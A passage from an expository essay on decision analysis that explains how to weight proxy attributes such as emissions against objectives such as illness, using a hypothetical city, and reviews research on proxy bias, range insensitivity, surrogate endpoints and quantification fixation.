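Twenty of the papers that Oliveira and colleagues reviewed reported trouble with choosing criteria and building attributes, including that the process is subjective. The complaint has some force. Two people who read a control's emissions off its specifications will write down the same number, but they may place a construction plan at different levels on the disruption scale, and one who wants a particular contractor to win can choose the more favorable level.

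Defenders reply that a proxy involves the same judgments but hides them. Keeney and Robilliard (1976), in *Assessing and Evaluating Environmental Impacts at Proposed Nuclear Power Plant Sites*, wrote that "there is no such thing as a value-free analysis," because even choosing the variables takes a value judgment. The river study shows how much judgment a physical measure can involve. Three experts measured shoreline in meters per meter of channel and agreed that 2 was the worst level. They chose 4, 17 and 60 as the best level, so a river that one expert considered perfect was near the bottom of another's range.

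The reply is right about values, but it doesn't fully answer the complaint about scoring. Using emissions requires one hard judgment, about how much a ton matters, while a constructed scale requires a new judgment for every option. But an analyst can check those judgments by having several people score the options separately, whereas an official's private guess about how many people a ton makes ill is much harder to check. Sahlin and colleagues relied on one expert, so nobody knows whether another would have placed the six responses at the same levels.

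A good scale also helps people see what they disagree about. Keeney and Robilliard imagine an industrialist who would be willing to clear a square mile of virgin forest for one 1,000-megawatt plant, and an environmentalist who would refuse even for five. Both could agree that the site is at level 8 on the ecologists' scale and differ only about how bad that is. The analyst can then compare the sites using each person's values and see whether the choice changes. If the attribute were acres cleared, a square mile of virgin forest would score the same as a square mile of plowed field.

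## Working out how much weight a proxy deserves

The city has no forecast of illness, and a constructed scale can't supply one. If nobody models the health effects, the officials will have to score the pollution controls by cost and by tons emitted. They have already agreed on weights of 0.4 for cost and 0.6 for illness, with illness ranging from 0 to 1,000 cases. They still need a weight for tons, which generally shouldn't be the 0.6 they gave illness.

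Fischer and colleagues studied choices involving cost, illness and emissions, and judged the weights people used against expected utility theory. The theory gives a definite weight for emissions once the officials have said how they value illness and someone has estimated, even roughly, how illness depends on emissions.

### The conditional-expectation rule

A control that leaves emissions at p tons will be followed by some number of cases, h, which nobody knows in advance. Suppose an expert can say how likely each number is. The value of p tons is then the expected utility of those numbers:

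uₚ(p) = E[uₕ(h) | p]

Here uₕ(h) is the utility of h cases, which runs from 0 at 1,000 cases to 1 at none. E stands for the average, and the bar means "given that emissions are p."

Keeney's impact model would give these probabilities for each option. The rule requires them only for each level of the proxy, so the officials can keep scoring options in tons.

It rests on two assumptions. The first is that the officials care about emissions only because emissions make people ill. The second is that once we know how many tons a control emits, knowing which control it is would not change our estimate of the number of cases. Both can fail, as later examples show.

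### Emissions in the city

Suppose emissions can range from 0 to 100 tons, and a local doctor gives these estimates of the number of cases (all invented, like the rest of the city's figures):

| Emissions | Probability 0.25 | Probability 0.5 | Probability 0.25 | Expected cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 tons | 100 | 300 | 500 | 300 |
| 100 tons | 400 | 700 | 1,000 | 700 |

Even with no emissions some people fall ill, because the plant isn't the only source of bad air. Each case counts the same to these officials, so uₕ is a straight line and only the expected number of cases matters. The utility is 0.3 at 100 tons and 0.7 at 0 tons, so the full range of emissions covers 0.4 of the utility scale for illness.

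When utility is a straight line, the weight follows from that share:

weight of proxy / weight of cost = (weight of objective / weight of cost) × share of the objective's range that the proxy's full swing is expected to cover

For the city this is (0.6 / 0.4) × 0.4 = 0.6. Emissions should have 0.6 times the weight of cost, which gives weights of 0.375 for emissions and 0.625 for cost. In dollars, the full swing in emissions is worth $60 million (400 expected cases prevented at $150,000 each), and the full swing in cost is worth $100 million. Dividing each by the $160 million total gives the same weights.

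Suppose a contractor offers a $90 million program that would cut emissions from 100 tons to 20. If illness falls linearly with emissions, each ton causes four cases, so the 80-ton cut would prevent 320. Preventing those cases is worth $48 million, so the city should refuse the offer.

Officials who carried over the weight of 0.6 from illness to emissions would accept the program. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the full swing in emissions is worth $150 million and an 80-ton cut is worth $120 million, so the program appears to gain $30 million. In fact the city would lose the equivalent of $42 million, because these weights value each case at $375,000, two and a half times the price its officials agreed on.

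The doctor's figures are only guesses, but they could be badly wrong and the city would still be right to refuse the program. The program is worth its cost only if it prevents at least 600 cases, and for that the full swing would have to prevent 750 instead of 400.

### When a proxy deserves the full weight

The weight of 0.6 was for preventing 1,000 cases of illness. Emissions would deserve all of it only if 100 tons were certain to make 1,000 people ill and 0 tons were certain to make nobody ill. Otherwise, cutting emissions from 100 tons to 0 covers only part of the range from 1,000 cases to none, and emissions deserve less weight. As long as illness is the only reason to care about emissions, their weight should never be more than 0.6 against 0.4 for cost.

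Carrying the weight over would also have been correct if the officials had set it for an illness range of 300 to 700 cases, the change that emissions can be expected to bring about. Illness would then have had a weight of 0.375, and emissions could have taken its place. Giving a proxy the objective's full weight is therefore usually a mistake about ranges, like keeping "illness is 60 percent" after cutting the range in half. It is harder to notice because the proxy's range is in tons instead of cases.

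A proxy doesn't deserve the full weight just because it correlates closely with the objective. If each ton always caused exactly one case, emissions would predict the change in illness perfectly, but the full swing would prevent only 100 cases, worth $15 million, so emissions would deserve a weight of about 0.13. Uncertainty in the doctor's estimates doesn't by itself lower the weight. If the doctor were sure of 300 cases at 0 tons and 700 at 100 tons, the weight would still be 0.375.

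### Curved utilities and curved relations

Uncertainty does matter if the officials' utility for illness is curved. They might think each additional case is worse than the one before, because the hospital fills up. One such curve is 1 − (h/1,000)². The expected utility is then 0.89 at 0 tons and 0.465 at 100 tons, a difference of 0.425. Applying the curve to the average numbers of cases, 300 and 700, gives a difference of only 0.40. The remaining 0.025 comes from the wider spread of outcomes at 100 tons, where there is a one-in-four chance of 1,000 cases.

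If preventing all 1,000 cases is still worth $150 million, the curve raises the value of the full swing from $60 million to about $64 million. A much sharper curve could raise it further. If officials cared only about keeping the number of cases below 600, say because the hospital has 600 beds, they would be sure to succeed at 0 tons and have a 25 percent chance at 100 tons, so the swing would cover 0.75 of the utility scale. No curve gives a larger share with the doctor's probabilities, provided that more illness is never better than less. Curvature alone therefore can't justify giving emissions the full weight.

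Baecher found a similar problem with averages in a published measure of radiation "burden," which added the dose from a plant's routine releases to the expected dose from accidents. On that measure, a plant that gives people 10 units every year scores the same as one that has a 1 percent chance each year of giving them 1,000 units and otherwise gives them none. Few people would be indifferent between those plants. If r is the routine dose and c the accidental dose, the measure uses u(r + E[c]), whereas under the theory one calculates the utilities first and then averages them. Baecher advised combining the two kinds of release only at that later stage.

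The relation between emissions and illness can also be curved. Suppose a smaller program costs $25 million and cuts emissions from 100 tons to 60. If every ton causes four cases, the program prevents 160 cases, worth $24 million, and the city should narrowly reject it. If the air is most dangerous when it is dirtiest, cutting the first 40 tons might prevent 250 of the 400 preventable cases, which would make the program worth $37.5 million. If health hardly improves until the air is fairly clean, the same cut might prevent only 60 cases, worth $9 million.

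In all three versions, the full swing prevents 400 cases and emissions have a weight of 0.375. The versions differ in the curve uₚ, which shows how much of the swing's value each ton contributes. An analyst who has the right weight can still go wrong by drawing a straight line between the curve's ends. That mistake wouldn't change the judgment of the $90 million program. Removing all the emissions is worth only $60 million, so an 80-ton cut couldn't be worth $90 million under any curve unless removing the last tons made people sicker.

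### One proxy for several objectives

Emissions may also cause haze. Suppose the full swing would prevent 50 hazy days a year as well as 400 cases, and the officials would pay $200,000 to avoid a hazy day. That raises the value of the swing by $10 million to $70 million, so emissions should get a weight of about 0.41. If the values of the objectives add, the analyst can work out the proxy's contribution to each objective separately and sum the results.

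This makes it harder to accuse anyone of giving a proxy too much weight. An official who gives emissions a weight of 0.41 isn't making a mistake if haze is part of the reason. Another official might think it wrong to put poison in the air even if nobody breathes it, so that lower emissions are partly a fundamental objective for that person. The accusation holds only if the official agrees that emissions matter solely because of illness, or if the other reasons are too small to justify the extra weight. In the city, those other reasons would have to be worth $90 million, one and a half times as much as the effect on illness, to justify a weight of 0.6.

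A radiation dose measure can stand in for several objectives that are easy to confuse. Baecher pointed out that a decision maker may feel very differently about one "statistical" death, spread over a population exposed to routine releases, and one actual death in an accident. Baecher recommended asking people whether they see a difference, having them value the health effects, and linking those effects to dose with probabilities. If that proved impossible, or if the decision maker already had a feeling for what a dose meant, Baecher was willing to have them value the dose directly. Valuing dose directly seems reasonable for a radiologist, but less so for a town councilor who has only recently learned the units.

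An analyst can apply the same two steps to a whole list of attributes. In *Using Attributes to Predict Objectives in Preference Models*, the decision maker starts with attributes that somebody else has chosen, identifies the objectives behind them, predicts each objective from the attributes and then weights the objectives. Computer simulations suggested that this produces less error than weighting the attributes directly, except when there are few attributes and objectives. The city has only two of each, so it has little reason to use the method on the basis of the simulations. A better reason is that an unexamined weight would have cost it $42 million in the $90 million program.

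### Several proxies for one objective

Suppose the officials worry that tons are too remote from what people breathe, so they add a second proxy, the concentration of the pollutant downtown. Asked about concentration by itself, they reason that its full swing also prevents 400 cases and value it at $60 million. Each $60 million figure is correct on its own, but if the analyst adds them, the total counts the same 400 cases twice and values them at $120 million. The program that cuts 80 tons also brings concentration 80 percent of the way down, so it scores $96 million and passes, although its effect on illness is still worth $48 million.

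This is double counting, and guides to decision analysis often warn about it. ACT Treasury, the finance department of the Australian Capital Territory, warns of it where criteria are not mutually exclusive. The British government's *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases* (2024) says that performance on one criterion shouldn't directly influence performance on another, but that analysts should not remove criteria just because their scores are correlated, unless a causal link is clear. That caution is sensible because expensive controls usually cut emissions more, so cost and emissions will be correlated, yet the city needs both criteria.

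People double count when they value one attribute for its effect on another that is also in the sum, or value two attributes for the same effect on something else. A causal link between two attributes doesn't by itself mean double counting. Illness causes hospital bills, but a city can reasonably count both as long as the $150,000 it would pay to prevent a case doesn't already include the bill.

Morton (2017), in *Multiattribute value elicitation*, describes a symptom that an analyst can look for. A house buyer wants a park nearby and also wants a swimming pool nearby, but cares much less about the pool if there is a park. Morton's explanation is that the buyer really wants somewhere to exercise, and replacing the two criteria with that one solves the problem. If the analyst kept both and added them, a house with a park and a pool would get credit twice for exercise that the buyer can only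 do once. (A buyer who also has a dog may want to keep the park on the list.)

Two proxies for one objective can still be better than one. If the city has a single air monitor downtown, the tons emitted may provide information about neighborhoods that the monitor misses. The analyst should then estimate the number of cases from both measures, which means replacing E[uₕ(h) | p] with E[uₕ(h) | p, q], where q is the concentration. Each proxy should get weight only for what it adds to the prediction. If emissions harm people only through the air downtown and the monitor measures that air perfectly, concentration gets the whole $60 million.

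### A proxy that predicts an outcome without changing it

Doctors have long dealt with proxies that fail in a different way. A clinical trial may have to run for many years before enough patients fall ill or die to show whether a treatment works, so researchers often measure a surrogate endpoint, such as a blood test, that they can observe sooner. This is hard to avoid in nutrition research because, as *Learning plug-in surrogate endpoints for randomized experiments* (Margueritte, Krijthe and colleagues, 2026) notes, few people can keep to a prescribed diet long enough for researchers to see who develops heart disease.

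A surrogate can predict the outcome well and still mislead. In the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, which began in the 1980s, doctors gave heart attack survivors drugs that suppress extra heartbeats, because patients with many extra beats were more likely to die. The drugs suppressed the beats, but patients who took encainide or flecainide, two of the drugs tested, died more often than patients who took a placebo. Anyone who had weighted extra beats by comparing death rates between patients with many and patients with few would have concluded that the drugs saved lives. Statisticians call this reversal the surrogate paradox.

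The same thing could happen to the city, to a lesser degree. Suppose the doctor got the figures of 300 and 700 cases by comparing clean districts with dirty ones. People in the dirty districts may also be older and live in damp houses. If those differences account for 250 of the 400 extra cases, cleaning the air would prevent only 150. The full swing would then be worth $22.5 million, and emissions would deserve a weight of about 0.18.

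The rule must therefore use the number of cases expected if the city *brings* emissions to p, which causal inference researchers write as E[uₕ(h) | do(p)]. This may differ from the number in places where emissions happen to be p, though the two agree if nothing else affects both emissions and illness.

Even then, a control might affect health by some route that doesn't show up in tons. A filter could catch the heavy dust and let through the finest particles, which weigh little but reach deep into the lungs. Tons would fall a long way and illness hardly at all. Margueritte and colleagues use a condition, named after the statistician Ross Prentice, that excludes such cases. Among people with the same background and the same surrogate measurements, the outcome must not depend on which treatment they received. The condition is easier to meet with several measurements than with one, but researchers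 still have to argue for it in each case. (The relation can also break down because someone is working to improve the proxy, a problem that becomes serious when people train AI systems on one.)

Margueritte and colleagues tested ways of learning a surrogate from data. The usual approach is to fit a formula that predicts the outcome from early measurements, then treat the prediction as if it were the outcome. In one set of simulations, the treatment changed the early measurements but not the outcome, while background factors affected both. The true effect was therefore zero, but estimates from the usual approach with a linear formula were off by 0.55 on average. For comparison, the true effects in their other simulations ranged from about 2 to 19.

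Their best method estimates how the treatment changes the early measurements for different kinds of people. It then looks for a formula that combines those measurements into a score, so that the treatment's effect on the score is as close as possible to its effect on the outcome for each kind of person. This reduced the average error to 0.20. They matched effects for each kind of person because matching the overall average is too easy. For almost any single measurement that a treatment changes, some multiplier will make its average change equal the average change in the outcome. If the city chose a price per ton that reproduced the health benefits of one past program, the match would be poor evidence that the price was right for the next program.

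They also used data from a real trial of early childhood support for premature babies with low birth weight. The outcome was IQ at age three, and the surrogates were measurements of the children's development up to age two. The researchers fitted the formulas to data from 70 percent of the children and tested them on the rest, among whom the program had raised IQ by 6.47 points. The ten methods they compared gave average estimates between 4.7 and 7.8 points, so all of them would have shown a year early that the program helped. This was a fairly easy test, since most methods relied heavily on a toddler test of mental development, which is similar to an IQ test. The estimates were also imprecise, and the interval for the best method ran from 2.75 to 8.03 points. A government could have used any of the formulas to learn whether the program worked. But if it had to decide how much to pay for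 the program, the choice of formula would have mattered, because the highest estimate made the program look two-thirds more valuable than the lowest.

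## The experiment that measured the overweighting

In 1987 Fischer and colleagues tested Keeney and Raiffa's objection to proxies by checking whether people give a proxy the right weight.

Each person in the experiment made two sets of judgments about pollution controls. In the first, they assessed utilities for outcomes that combined a cost with an amount of illness. In the second, the outcomes combined a cost with a level of emissions, an indirect measure of illness.

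This pairing let the researchers judge people by their own values. Someone who would pay a lot to prevent illness should also pay a lot to cut emissions, so doing both isn't a bias. The first set of answers shows how a person trades illness against money. Those answers, combined with the probabilities linking emissions to illness, imply a weight for emissions, just as the city officials' price per case and the doctor's estimates implied 0.375. The second set shows the weight the person actually gave emissions.

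Almost all the subjects gave emissions too much weight. Fischer and colleagues call the bias large and report that it caused a substantial loss of expected utility in a simulated policy decision. Their abstract gives no figures for the bias, the loss or the number of subjects, and leaves out what the subjects learned about how emissions affect illness.

Nearly everyone erred in the same direction, which suggests that people were probably using a shortcut instead of working out the effect of emissions. If they had tried to work it out and done it badly, some would presumably have ended up too high and others too low.

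### Three possible shortcuts

Fischer and colleagues modeled three shortcuts, which they named best guess, worst case and relative importance. The abstract defines only the last, in which people weight objectives by their general attitudes about which matter more, without working out how much of one they would give up for another. The names of the other two suggest that people replace the range of possible illness with one figure, either the most likely or the worst.

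On that reading, the three shortcuts lead the city's officials to quite different values for cutting emissions from 100 tons to none. The doctor's most likely figures are 700 cases at 100 tons and 300 at 0 tons, so an official who uses best guesses expects the cut to prevent 400 cases and values it at $60 million. This happens to be the right answer, because each case counts the same and the most likely figures equal the averages. The worst figures are 1,000 and 500 cases, so an official who plans for the worst expects the cut to prevent 500 cases and values it at $75 million. An official who relies on relative importance reasons that pollution control is about health, carries over the weight of 0.6, and values the cut at $150 million.

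To see what each shortcut would cost, suppose contractors offer the city many programs, one at a time. Each would make the 80-ton cut that is really worth $48 million, and their prices are spread evenly from $0 to $100 million.

| Shortcut | Value of full swing | Weight of emissions | Value placed on an 80-ton cut | Prices wrongly accepted | Average loss per offer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best guess | $60 million | 0.375 | $48 million | None | None |
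| Worst case | $75 million | 0.43 | $60 million | $48–60 million | $0.7 million |
| Relative importance | $150 million | 0.6 | $120 million | $48–100 million | $13.5 million |

The official who relies on relative importance accepts every offer, including the 52 percent that the city should refuse. The average loss is almost 19 times as large as with the worst-case shortcut, because an official who uses a higher weight accepts more bad programs, and worse ones. But if every program cost less than $48 million, none of these weights would lead to a mistake. The loss that Fischer and colleagues found must also depend partly on the options in their simulation.

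Best guesses and worst cases can also produce a weight that is too low. With the curved utility considered earlier, the full swing is worth about $64 million, but an official using best guesses would still value it at $60 million. If some other cause could make 1,000 people ill even with no emissions, an official who looked only at worst cases would see no benefit in cutting emissions. An official using relative importance would give emissions the full weight of illness, which is too much whenever emissions account for only part of the illness range. This shortcut is therefore the most natural explanation for why nearly everyone erred in the same direction.

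The paired answers also let researchers compare the shortcuts person by person. For example, an official who would pay $400 million to prevent all 1,000 cases gives illness a weight of 0.8. That official's weight for emissions should be 0.62 with best guesses, 0.67 with worst cases and 0.8 with relative importance. Fischer and colleagues report that their results strongly favored relative importance.

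Relative importance explained the results better than two alternatives, but there are other possible explanations. If everyone answered the questions about illness first, some people may have repeated those answers for emissions, either to seem consistent or because the first number stuck in their minds. This would produce the same weights as relative importance. Researchers could test which explanation is right by asking one group about illness and another about emissions.

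### Weights that ignore the range

Experiments without proxies give more support to relative importance. In theory, an attribute's weight should change in proportion to its range. If people set weights from general attitudes, however, the weights should hardly change when an analyst changes the range. Researchers call this failure to adjust weights enough "range insensitivity."

Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt (1978), in *Are Importance Weights Sensitive to the Range of Alternatives*, had 24 psychology students evaluate apartments and sites for a liquefied natural gas plant, with six attributes for each. The students gave 10 points to the least important attribute and rated the others as multiples of it. The researchers explicitly told them to take the ranges into account and worked through an example. Then the students did both problems again with one range changed. For some, the range of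 break-ins per year changed from 0–20 to 0–15, and for others it changed from 0–15 to 0–20. Four students couldn't follow the instructions, and the other 20 failed to adjust their weights appropriately.

This was a hard test because cutting a range by a quarter calls for only a modest change in weight, which people who think in round numbers could easily miss. The researchers therefore tried a simpler test, in which they described cars by only two attributes and doubled the range of one. When they asked outright whether the weights should change, most people said no.

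Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt suggest that people have a plausible range in mind and don't want to revise their weights because of an accidental change in what is on offer. This is understandable, since someone choosing an apartment doesn't care less about crime when the worst apartment is rented to someone else. But the analyst then applies the weight to a range the person wasn't thinking of. Having people use the range they have in mind did not solve the problem in von Nitzsch and Weber (1993), which found that weights based on an intuitive range were no better than weights given over other ranges.

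The way the analyst asks considerably affects the weights people give. In *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models* (1995), Fischer, first author of the proxy study, compared three methods of asking for weights. Baron (2000), in *Measuring value tradeoffs*, describes an example in which job offers had starting salaries from $25,000 to $35,000 and either 10 to 20 or 5 to 25 vacation days. When people simply rated importance, they gave vacation no more weight relative to salary with the wider range. If someone gives vacation half the weight of salary both times, 10 days are worth $5,000 with the narrower range, or $500 a day. With the wider range, 20 days are worth $5,000, so the value of a day falls to $250 for no reason.

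Researchers measure the adjustment on an index where 0 means people did not adjust their weights and 1 means they adjusted them correctly. In *The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis*, Monat (2009) gives Fischer's results as 0.12 for direct ratings of importance, 0.62 for swing weighting and 0.63 to 0.78 for methods in which people make explicit trade-offs. Von Nitzsch and Weber, who devised the index, got results from 0.17 to 0.75, with a mean of 0.34. So people can adjust their weights for ranges to some extent, especially when they have to compare one swing with another, but on average they adjust too little with every method.

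Adjusting weights too little can change a decision. Monat imagines a buyer choosing among three cars priced at $15,900, $16,000 and $16,100, who gives price a weight of 0.7 and fuel economy, performance and style 0.1 each. The cheapest car wins, although it is the worst or joint worst on everything except price. If the buyer adjusts the weights fully for the tiny range of prices, the most expensive car wins easily. If the buyer adjusts them only partly, with the index of 0.62 that Fischer found for swing weighting, the cheapest car still wins, by 5.07 points to 4.94 out of 10. Monat designed the example to show the problem, and accepts that in many real analyses adjusting too little doesn't affect the conclusion.

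Some of the evidence in Monat's survey is weaker than it looks. Monat counts a 1991 study by Beattie and Baron as showing insensitivity to range in five of six experiments, but Baron describes the same work as mostly good news. Participants rated whole options, and the researchers inferred how much of one attribute participants would exchange for another. That rate *should* stay the same when the range changes, because it reflects the value of a unit, not the weight of the whole range.

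People don't always keep the value of a unit constant, either. In later experiments with ratings of whole options, Baron found that people tend to judge a saving as a share of the total price. In a more recent experiment, Somerville (*Range-Dependent Attribute Weighting in Consumer Choice*, 2021) estimated that the average participant would pay around 17 percent more when a seemingly irrelevant option was added to the set.

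### From ranges to proxies

In 1984, Stewart and Ely also studied pollution control. According to Monat, they used swing weighting, found that people adjusted their weights far too little for the range, and suggested that the weights expressed general attitudes toward the criteria instead of specific trade-offs. Three years later, Fischer and colleagues gave nearly the same explanation for a different kind of mistake.

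Baron thinks many failures of this sort could come from a tendency to give the same answer regardless of the question. In a 1995 study by Jones-Lee, Loomes and Philips, people would pay only 20 percent more for a car safety device that lowered their risk of injury by 12 in 100,000 than for one that lowered it by 4 in 100,000. The larger reduction should be worth about three times as much. Overweighting a proxy fits this pattern, because an official asked about emissions gives the answer that would have suited a question about health. Baron leaves open whether all these failures have a single cause.

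Beattie and Baron found that the range affected people's trade-offs for some attributes, particularly those whose numbers had no clear connection to a fundamental objective, such as exam grades. Judging a change by its share of the range is reasonable if you know nothing else about what the numbers mean. A 10-point gain on an exam may be large if scores run from 20 to 50 and small if they run from 0 to 60.

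Tons of emissions are probably like exam grades for most people. An official who doesn't know whether 100 tons is a lot can still see that it is the worst level on the page and that 0 is the best. The official could then easily treat the whole swing as the difference between a sick town and a healthy one, and give it all the weight that health deserves. This would explain why even someone who would notice that a range of 400 cases is shorter than a range of 1,000 might give a proxy too much weight. But this is a conjecture, and the range experiments did not test it.

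### Which answer was wrong

If people rely on general attitudes when they weight emissions, they may do the same when they weight illness. That makes it harder to say they *over*weighted the proxy.

The city's officials gave illness a weight of 0.6 because they had agreed on a price of $150,000 per case. Suppose instead that they had never discussed a price, and gave 0.6 first to illness and later to emissions because health feels somewhat more important than money. The two weights conflict, since the first implies $150,000 per case and the second $375,000. But the officials might decide on reflection that $375,000 is closer to what they would pay. In that case 0.6 was the right weight for emissions, and their mistake would have been to underweight illness, the fundamental objective, which should have had 0.79 because of its longer range.

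Fischer and colleagues judged the answers about emissions against the utilities that people gave for illness. Illness is the natural standard because it is what people care about and they can judge it without inference. But the students in 1978 presumably cared about break-ins for their own sake too, and their weights still didn't follow the range. So the experiment is strong evidence that people's weights for a proxy and for its objective are inconsistent, but weaker evidence that the proxy causes the whole gap. The same caution applies to the loss of expected utility, if the researchers calculated it from the answers about illness.

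Either way, the two weights can't both be right, and an analyst shouldn't trust one of them without checking it.

If the researchers gave their subjects exact probabilities and the subjects still gave emissions too much weight, the subjects failed to use information they had. If the subjects had only a general idea that pollution makes people sick, some may have believed that it did more damage than the researchers' figures implied. Others may have cared about haze or wildlife. These explanations could account for a small excess, but the city's figures showed that they would have to be extreme to account for a large one.

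### A bias classed as hard to correct

Montibeller and von Winterfeldt (2015), in *Cognitive and Motivational Biases in Decision and Risk Analysis*, sorted biases into those that analysts can easily correct and those that tend to be hard to correct with logic, training, tools or breaking the question into parts. They put proxy bias and range insensitivity in the second group. For proxy bias they cite a single study, apparently the 1987 experiment. That experiment set out to detect and explain the bias, and its abstract mentions no attempt to correct it. So the classification is mainly the judgment of two experienced analysts, one of whom had run the range experiments in 1978.

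Their definition of proxy bias, giving a proxy a *larger* weight than the fundamental objective, also differs slightly from what Fischer and colleagues found. With relative importance, the proxy gets the *same* weight as the objective, which is already too much. An official who gives 0.6 to illness and 0.6 to emissions would not have proxy bias on this definition, even though the official would pay two and a half times the agreed price for each case prevented.

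Montibeller and von Winterfeldt also class proxy bias as "psychophysically based," meaning it comes from a faulty mapping between physical stimuli and people's responses to them. They contrast such errors with "strategy-based" ones, which come from using a poor method and which they expect analysts to correct easily. Judging a weight by general importance looks very much like a poor method, so if Fischer and colleagues are right about the cause, proxy bias may be strategy-based and easier to correct.

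Montibeller and von Winterfeldt call the neglect of base rates easy to correct because the analyst can ask for the base rates separately. Proxy bias may be correctable in a similar way. An analyst can ask separately what a case of illness is worth and how much illness emissions cause, which is close to the remedy they recommend. This is difficult in practice because somebody has to know how much illness the emissions cause. The students in 1978 still went wrong after the researchers had carefully explained that ranges matter, which suggests that an explanation alone won't do much.

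Nobody appears to have published a replication of the 1987 experiment, successful or failed. *The Construction of Preferences for Crux and Sentinel Product Attributes* (MacDonald, Gonzalez and Papalambros, 2007) may be the closest study. It examines product attributes that are easy to assess and that people associate with important attributes that are hard to assess, but it doesn't repeat the comparison between the weight a proxy gets and the weight it deserves.

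The lack of failed replications is not reassuring if nobody has tried to replicate the experiment. Montibeller (2018), in *Behavioral Challenges in Policy Analysis with Conflicting Objectives*, calls research on how people judge values "rather limited" compared with research on how they judge probabilities. Sun (2026), in *Cognitive Biases and Mitigation Strategies within Multi-Attribute Value Theory*, still lists proxy bias as psychophysically based and cites the 1987 paper, but tests four other biases. Sun also found that status quo bias affected the weights people gave, but that working through the full method greatly reduced its effect on the final decision. A new proxy experiment should therefore measure people's choices as well as their weights.

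Changing the range for illness could also test the explanation. With a range of 300 to 700 cases, illness and emissions would deserve the same weight. People who relied on relative importance would weight them equally and would no longer overweight the proxy compared with the objective. If people still gave emissions more weight than illness, something about the proxy itself would have to be causing the extra weight.

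## Other experiments in which a measure draws too much weight

A control's emissions figure is not only less direct than a forecast of illness but also an exact number, taken from a specification sheet instead of somebody's judgment. The plant's manager may even earn a bonus for lowering it. Psychologists and accounting researchers have tested whether features like these are enough to make people give a measure extra weight. If they are, a city could overweight emissions even if its officials never used the relative importance heuristic.

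### A number next to a picture

In *Does counting change what counts?*, Chang, Kirgios and colleagues (2024) asked 1,000 people to choose between two hotels. Hotel Milton cost $100 a night and had three stars, while Hotel Luxe cost $400 and had five. Half the participants saw the price as a number and the rating as a row of star symbols. The other half saw the rating as a number and the price as a row of cash symbols, one for each $100. Of those who saw the rating as a number, 51.6 percent chose Hotel Luxe, compared with 33.0 percent of those who saw the price as a number.

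The researchers call this quantification fixation. They ran 21 experiments with more than 23,000 people, publishing their plans in advance, and found the effect in 20. (The other one tested a possible cause.)

Symbols are a slightly unfair comparison, because the gap between one cash symbol and four may look smaller than the gap between $100 and $400. Later experiments therefore used words, with a key that translated them into numbers. In one, 2,000 people chose which of two software engineers to promote. One was more likely to advance through the ranks, and the other more likely to stay at the company. In the key, for example, "almost certain" meant 95 percent.

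| What participants saw as numbers | Share choosing the engineer more likely to advance |
|---|---|
| Both likelihoods | 27.9% |
| Neither likelihood | 32.7% |
| Only the likelihood of advancing | 44.2% |
| Only the likelihood of staying | 21.8% |

The first two rows don't differ significantly, so using numbers for both attributes didn't change people's choices, and the distortion came from using them for only one.

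The effect also appeared when choices had real consequences. In a nationally representative sample of 602 Americans, each deciding which of two charities would get a dollar, the share choosing one of them rose from 25.9 to 56.0 percent when the researchers changed which score was shown as a number. In another experiment, participants hired a worker and earned five cents for each trivia question the worker got right. Math scores predicted trivia performance better than scores for another skill did. Participants who saw the math scores as bar graphs and the other scores as numbers earned 6 percent less than those who saw the formats reversed.

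People might rely on the numeric attribute because it seems more important, which would make this another case of relative importance. A diner might assume, for example, that people only put numbers on things that matter. Chang and colleagues tested this explanation with a choice between a cheaper restaurant and a closer one. Changing which attribute was numeric shifted people's choices by about 26 percentage points. In a separate experiment, they asked people which attribute of the same restaurants was more important. When cost was numeric, 72.4 percent said cost, compared with 76.4 percent when travel time was numeric.

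So the format changed people's choices but not what they said mattered. With the relative importance heuristic, people's weights come from what they say matters, so the cause here is probably different. But the question asked only which attribute came first, so it could have missed people who put cost first in both formats but cared about it somewhat more when they saw a number.

Chang and colleagues attribute the effect to numbers being easier to compare. They tested this with two plans for a park, one more beneficial to the community and the other more efficient. With scores of 75/100 and 25/100, 84.1 percent of people chose the more beneficial plan when benefit was given as a number, and 75.0 percent did when efficiency was. When the same scores were written as 51/68 and 23/92, which are much harder to compare, the shares were 72.7 and 78.4 percent, so giving an attribute as a number no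 longer increased its weight and may have reduced it. The effect was also stronger among people who felt comfortable with numbers, though their actual skill with numbers made no difference.

Tons are easy to compare because an official can see that 40 is half of 80 without knowing how either amount affects people's health. If the same table describes disruption to residents in words, the official will probably favor the control with fewer tons. But quantification fixation is a poor explanation for the 1987 result, in which people overweighted emissions against cost, because cost is normally given as a number too, and the engineers showed that choices hardly change when both attributes have the same format.

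### Records and opinions

People also treat some numbers as more authoritative than others. In *Differential Weighting of Objective Versus Subjective Measures in Performance Evaluation*, Dai, Kuang and Tang (2018) had 71 managers on a training program in China rate two fictional heads of distribution centers. One head did better on two objective measures from company records, including the share of warehouse capacity in use. The other did better by the same margin on two subjective measures that a vice president scored out of 100, including how well the head handled emergencies. The researchers told the managers that the vice president's scores had been about as accurate and reliable as the records.

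The head with the better records got an average overall rating of 82.5, against 80.8 for the one with the better scores from the vice president. Every measure was a number, so quantification fixation can't explain the gap. Dai and colleagues attribute it to "lay scientism," a belief that information from instruments and records is more scientific than human judgment. They cite an earlier experiment in which most people chose a stereo with more power, a technical figure, over one with a richer sound that they expected to enjoy more.

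A gap of less than two points on a 100-point scale is small, and the follow-up evidence is no stronger. In a second experiment, 40 managers rated two heads, one better at innovation and the other at using warehouse space. Some managers saw the vice president's rating of innovation out of 100, and the rest saw a growth rate calculated from project records. They rated the more innovative head 1.8 points below the other when the score came from the vice president and 1.9 points above when it came from the records. With so few people the difference could be chance (p = 0.066, one-sided), and the two scores had different units. Dai and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with the same growth rate for everyone, but told one group that the vice president had estimated it. That group again rated the more innovative head lower (p = 0.049), while the other group's ratings of the two heads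 didn't differ significantly.

Importance doesn't seem to explain this effect either. When 34 other managers rated the measures' importance without knowing how the company had obtained them, the average ratings all fell between 8.2 and 8.5 on an 11-point scale. A simpler explanation is that some participants didn't believe the assurance about the vice president. Dai and colleagues didn't check whether participants believed it, and managers who have seen bosses favor their friends have reason to doubt it.

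The finding suggests a disadvantage of constructed scales for the city. An engineer's rating of a construction plan on the disruption scale is a subjective measure in Dai and colleagues' sense, so officials may give it too little weight compared with a figure in tons from a specification sheet, even when both are equally reliable.

### Surrogation

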